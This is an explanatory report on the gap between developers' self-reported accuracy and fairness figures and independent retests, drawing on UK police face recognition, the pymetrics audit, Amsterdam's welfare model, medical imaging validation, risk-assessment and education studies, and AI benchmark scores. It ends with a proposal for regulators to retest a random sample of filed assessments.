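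### Face recognition in the British police database

British police forces can use an image from a security camera or a phone to search about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office, the interior ministry, provides the software, which comes from the company Cognitec. The ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test the software's accuracy for different groups.

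The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested facial recognition software with photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, mixed into about 180,000 police photographs. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people in this collection and 3,914 for people who were not in it, where any match had to be wrong. A threshold sets how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. Without one, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

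| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | False match, searches for Black women | False match, searches for white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The same software can therefore look flawless or badly biased, depending on the threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the threshold in use. But according to the Home Office summary, the software finds the right person over 99% of the time at the setting police use, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At thresholds in that range, at least 2.7% of the searches for absent people produced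 a false match.

Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This ratio comes from the rates at a setting of 0.80 and is imprecise, because the rate for white women was close to zero and the test included only 60 Black women. The ratio is about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. The disparity itself is not in doubt, because the difference in false positive rates at 0.80 between white people and the other two groups, Asian and Black people, was far too large to be due to chance.

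A false match harms the person wrongly matched in the police database, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated the ethnic mix of the people wrongly matched at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the search images had the same ethnic mix as arrests. Black people would make up about 10% of the people police searched for but 25% of the false top matches. However, the test collection held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, which the real database probably does not.

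The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people searched for. When the search images included equal numbers from each group, about 34% of searches for people who were not in the database produced a match at this threshold. With the same software and threshold, the figure fell to 13% when the groups were mixed in the proportions found in arrests.

Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The laboratory's work showed how large the differences could be, but the public learned about it late. Wilding and Boffey found that police chiefs heard of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

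That fall is much steeper than the laboratory's figures would suggest. In the test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced the share of right answers only from 99.8% to 91.9%. Either most of the leads that police lost were wrong, or true matches score lower on blurred security footage than on the laboratory's clear photographs. The two explanations have opposite implications for policy, and the published percentages don't show which is right. Police would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads to find out.

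In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The laboratory was independent of Cognitec, but the Home Office, which provided the system, commissioned the test and published the results more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias.

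The software version also matters. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5, which dates from 2020, when 5.9 was current. NIST's sealed tests have recorded improvements since then.

A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025) explains that the Home Office commissioned the test so that forces could check whether they were meeting their legal duty on equality. The police chiefs' council updated its impact assessments as a result. The Home Office bought replacement software from another company, Idemia, and a separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes the same laboratory's test of it. The Home Office said the new software could run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

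Police say that trained staff review every match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some acted on matches without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Earlier that month, the government had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

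### An audit that confirmed the developer's claim

Outside tests sometimes support the developer's claims. The hiring company pymetrics asked candidates to play short computer games and used the results to recommend some of them to employers. It said it checked each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the software did this, and whether mistakes or manipulation by staff could bypass the check. Wilson and colleagues had access to the source code and found that the safeguards worked largely as the company had described.

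The auditors examined the version and metric covered by the company's claim, so their findings can be compared with it, and the two agree. Access to the code made the comparison possible.

However, the audit didn't establish that the games identify good employees, or that a model that passes before release will treat an employer's real applicants equally. It also left out disability, which could easily affect how someone plays a computer game. Pymetrics employees also co-wrote the paper, a tie to the company beyond the payment and publication terms described earlier. The audit is now dated, since another hiring company, Harver, bought pymetrics in 2022.

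### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and trained it on past investigations. In early tests, which the city ran without an outside tester, the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. After the city changed the weight of different cases in the training data, the disparity on its historical data shrank.

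The city then tried the adjusted model on new applications in 2023. The model was again biased, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also selected cases no better than the city's caseworkers did. The city ended the project that year.

The result changed because the new applicants differed from the old cases, for which the developer's first result may have been correct. The pilot's result is also unusually believable because the city had spent years on the model and had good reason to hope for a better result.

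The city gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* access to the model and to data on its results, so outsiders could examine the decision afterwards. The journalists published their account in 2025, after the pilot had ended and the city had gone back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate.

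## How large the gap is on average and what explains it

Nobody appears to have measured the average gap between self-reported and independent results for filed impact assessments, but researchers in medicine, criminal justice, education and AI have compared large numbers of such results for similar tools.

### Medical algorithms on new patients

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies of software that diagnoses disease from medical images. The studies covered 86 algorithms, each tested on both data from its development and outside data, and 70 of them (81%) did worse on the outside data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%), on a scale from 0 to 1 like the AUC's.

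If new data made no difference, about half of the algorithms would do worse by chance, and 70 of 86 is far more than that. The typical size of the fall is less certain. Yu and colleagues could not calculate a combined average because the algorithms dealt with different diseases and the studies used different measures. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2019, reports an average fall in performance of 6% across 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, with individual results ranging from a 4% rise to a 44% fall. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share some studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

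Newer studies show a similar pattern. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies that met their criteria, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. Performance can fall much more at a single cut-off. When researchers tested a model for detecting neck fractures on older patients, it still found about 85% of the fractures, but the share of uninjured patients it wrongly flagged rose from 6% to 30%.

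These reviews compare results on old data with results on new data, and the same team often ran both tests. In *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, 22 of the 32 external validations appeared in the same paper as the model itself. The median fall there was 0.029, on a measure similar to the AUC. In *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, the developers carried out all 106 external validations. Developers who publish lower scores on new patients are disclosing weaknesses in their own products, so these falls can't show what developers leave out.

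### Tools tested by their designers and by others

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compares studies by a tool's designers with studies by other researchers. It covers nine common tools that clinicians use to judge whether a prisoner or psychiatric patient will offend. The tools are scoring schemes rather than AI, but their designers also have an interest in good results, because they may sell manuals and training or work as expert witnesses. The review includes 104 samples with 30,165 people. For 12 of the samples, one of the tool's designers was an author of the study.

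Singh, Grann and Fazel measured accuracy with the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool has a ratio of 1. The ratio averaged 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool flags half of the people who don't offend, it would flag 86% of those who do by the designers' figure and 75% by the independent figure.

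The doubling is uncertain because it depends on counting people at moderate risk as flagged. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Singh, Grann and Fazel counted only the high-risk group, or when they treated a tool's translators as designers. There were so few designers' samples that a real effect could easily lose significance in checks like these. Earlier reviews had also disagreed. One found higher accuracy in designers' studies of three tools, but the designers of two of those tools reanalysed the evidence and found no such advantage.

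Education research gives a clearer result. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of studies of teaching programmes. For the same programme, effects were 1.7 times as large in studies that the developer had conducted or funded as in independent studies. If a reading programme really moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, a study that exaggerated the effect 1.7 times would put the pupil at the 63rd. A school that compared this study with an independent study of a rival programme could easily choose the worse programme.

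### AI companies' benchmark scores

Benchmarks allow a closer comparison, because an outsider can ask the same model the same questions. The research group Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers. The developers' published scores ranged from 2.7 percentage points below Epoch's own results to 2.8 above them, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

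The result suggests that developers didn't exaggerate their scores by much, but it can't rule out small exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so an overstatement would have had to be roughly 4 to 6 points to stand out. One of the eight scores, for a model from Mistral, came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. The other seven were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, a gap that could be due to chance.

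*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) found a larger gap. Across 194 pairs of scores for the same model and benchmark, companies' own scores averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data, so many of the pairs share a benchmark and are not separate pieces of evidence. According to the project's description of its methods, SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model helped judge whether two tests had the same set-up when the records were incomplete, so some pairs may compare different set-ups.

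A different set-up can easily account for five points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's results varied from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On a programming test, GPT-5's score changed by up to 11 points with the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and controls how it works through a task. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) was prompted by two reports that used different scaffolds and gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model.

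Chance also affects the gap. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one unchanged test, in which a language model helped grade the answers. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. On such a test, two honest testers who each ran it once would differ by about 6 points on average. A developer who ran it 23 times and published only the best score would report a result 7 points above the average.

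Most scores have no independent score to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that, among about 102,000 published results, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. When several parties reported scores for the same combination, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2% of cases. In a narrower set of 181 comparisons between organisations, 52% exceeded the threshold. Neither percentage measures how often developers exaggerate, because both include scores that are too low as well as too high.

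The published records seldom show why results differ. Reuel and colleagues found that, for 180 combinations reported by both a developer and an outsider, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders gave only 17% of them on average.

### Four explanations for a gap

A developer's result can be better than an independent one for four main reasons, apart from chance and plain mistakes. Detecting each one requires a different comparison.

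| Explanation | Example for the CV tool | Comparison that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the development data | The tool learned to prefer a CV template that one employer's best applicants happened to use | The developer's test data with new CVs from the same employer |
| A different population | Another employer's applicants are mostly school leavers | New CVs from the first employer with new CVs from the other |
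| A favourable choice of metric or sample | The developer reports the AUC but not the tool's sensitivity for women | The reported figure with a set of measures and samples fixed in advance |
| Suppression of bad results | The developer ran eight tests and filed one | The filed results with a complete test log |

Suppose the developer reports an AUC of 0.85 and an independent team gets 0.70 at another employer, with enough CVs in each test that chance explains little of the difference. The team repeats the developer's test and gets 0.85, so the calculation was right. On new CVs from the original employer, the team gets 0.80. The change of employer therefore accounts for 0.10 of the gap. The remaining 0.05 may be due to overfitting, but the developer may also have tried several test sets and reported the highest score. The team would need the test log to find out.

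The radiology reviews can't separate these explanations, because the external tests often changed the hospital and the patients at the same time. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* reports that many studies did no external testing and relied on data from the algorithm's development, which can hide overfitting. Suleman and colleagues describe an experiment that does isolate the effect of the training data. Researchers trained a model to find signs of multiple sclerosis in brain scans, with and without artificial examples added to the training data. On outside scans, the AUC was 0.933 with the extra examples and 0.836 without them, so the original training data was evidently too narrow.

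In the violence review, Singh, Grann and Fazel excluded studies that had calibrated the tools and applied standard cut-offs to the rest, so overfitting and favourable cut-offs are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The designers may have suppressed poor results, or tested their tools on the kind of people the tools were built for. After adjustment for type of offence, ethnicity and age, the difference was only borderline significant. Designers may also make sure that staff apply a tool correctly, which would make it more accurate in their studies than in ordinary use.

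In education, Rebecca Wolf and colleagues compared studies of the same programme, so the gap they found can't simply be due to developers having better programmes. They found some evidence that developers bury disappointing results. Independent researchers usually have to give their funder a report whatever the outcome, whereas a developer can decide not to release one. According to Kappan, an education magazine, researchers might also leave out pupils who are unlikely to benefit or write their own tests of success. In *The dark side of education research*, an article by the education news site The Hechinger Report, Wolf said there were probably some cases of fraud, but she would not call it fraud across the board.

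Benchmark comparisons use the same questions for both evaluations, so the population can't differ. But a model that has memorised the questions will do well whether the developer or an outsider tests it, so these comparisons can't detect overfitting, and testing for it requires new questions.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. It first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On a set of benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance, it matched one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's choice of tests can explain this difference even if every score it reported was accurate. But CAISI's set included unpublished tests, so part of the difference could also come from overfitting to public ones.

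### Why a fall on new data does not prove bias

A model can perform worse in a new place even if every risk it predicts there is correct. Suppose a model uses only a patient's age group, young or old, to predict the risk of a disease. It predicts 10% for young patients and 50% for old patients, and both figures are correct at two hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 500 | 100 |
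| Old patients | 500 | 900 |
| Pairs of one sick and one healthy patient that the model ranks correctly | 54% | 16% |
| Pairs with equal scores | 40% | 82% |
| AUC, counting equal scores as half | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The AUC falls because hospital B's patients are more alike, so the model has less to distinguish them by. A regulator who saw only the two AUCs might suspect the developer of exaggerating, even though the model's predicted risks were equally accurate at both hospitals. The outside team would have to compare the predicted risks with the patients' actual outcomes.

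Scores also tend to fall after developers select their best models for further testing. In the review of heart disease models, no model with an AUC below 0.7 received an external test. An unusually high first score is often partly due to luck that is unlikely to recur, so the average score will fall in the next test even if developers report everything.

A good score on new data also doesn't prove that a system works, because the new data may be easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes a public set of breast ultrasound images containing very straightforward examples, on which almost any competent model might do well.

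### Which systems outsiders test

Published gaps between developers' figures and outsiders' results are a poor guide to the typical system, because outsiders rarely choose what to test at random. Journalists tend to investigate a tool after complaints, and editors are reluctant to run a story that a developer's figure was correct.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a seriously misleading self-reported result. Outsiders test 40% of those, because complaints drew attention to them, but only 2% of the other 900. They find a serious divergence in 40 of the 58 systems they test, or 69%. If they publish every divergence but only a third of the agreements, 40 of the 46 published results, or 87%, are divergences. The true share across all 1,000 systems is 10%, even though every published result is accurate.

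Selection can also make developers look better than they are, because companies may allow outside tests only when they expect good results. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), only eight of 40 technical reports on openly available language models included any third-party evaluation. Of the 101 stomach cancer models, 81 were never externally validated. Nobody knows whether those untested models would have done better or worse than the tested ones.

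Agreement is easier to find when an agency publishes a full assessment of each system it examines. In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI (2026) presented its own results alongside the developer's. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable model of its kind at release. But two prominent Chinese language models are not representative of the hiring and benefits software that impact assessments cover.

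### Retesting a random sample

A regulator could avoid the problem by choosing which systems to retest at random. The study would have five steps.

1. The regulator draws 100 assessments at random from all those filed in a year that report a test result.
2. An independent team decides, before it runs any tests, which measures to use and how large a difference counts as a divergence.
3. The team repeats the developer's test on the original data and version, and then tests the same version on new cases from the original population and from the deployer.
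4. It compares the filed figure with the developer's complete test log.
5. The regulator publishes every result, including the agreements and the systems that the team could not test.

If 20 of the 100 results diverged, the 95% confidence interval for the share of divergent results among all filed assessments would run from about 13% to 29%, which is precise enough to tell a rare problem from a common one. Refusals would quickly make the estimate less useful. If 15 developers refused and 20 of the other 85 results diverged, the share in the full sample could be anywhere from 20% to 35%. The law would therefore have to require developers to keep and hand over the tested version, the data and the log. Even with no refusals, the study would miss organisations that never filed an assessment.

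No regulator appears to have published such a study of algorithmic impact assessments. The back-checks in Gujarat come closest in method, but they measured factory pollution. New York's state auditors did not retest any hiring tools, and NIST tests only the face recognition algorithms that developers choose to submit. Canadian departments had published so few assessments by August 2024 that a regulator might be able to retest every system for which they reported a figure, instead of drawing a sample.
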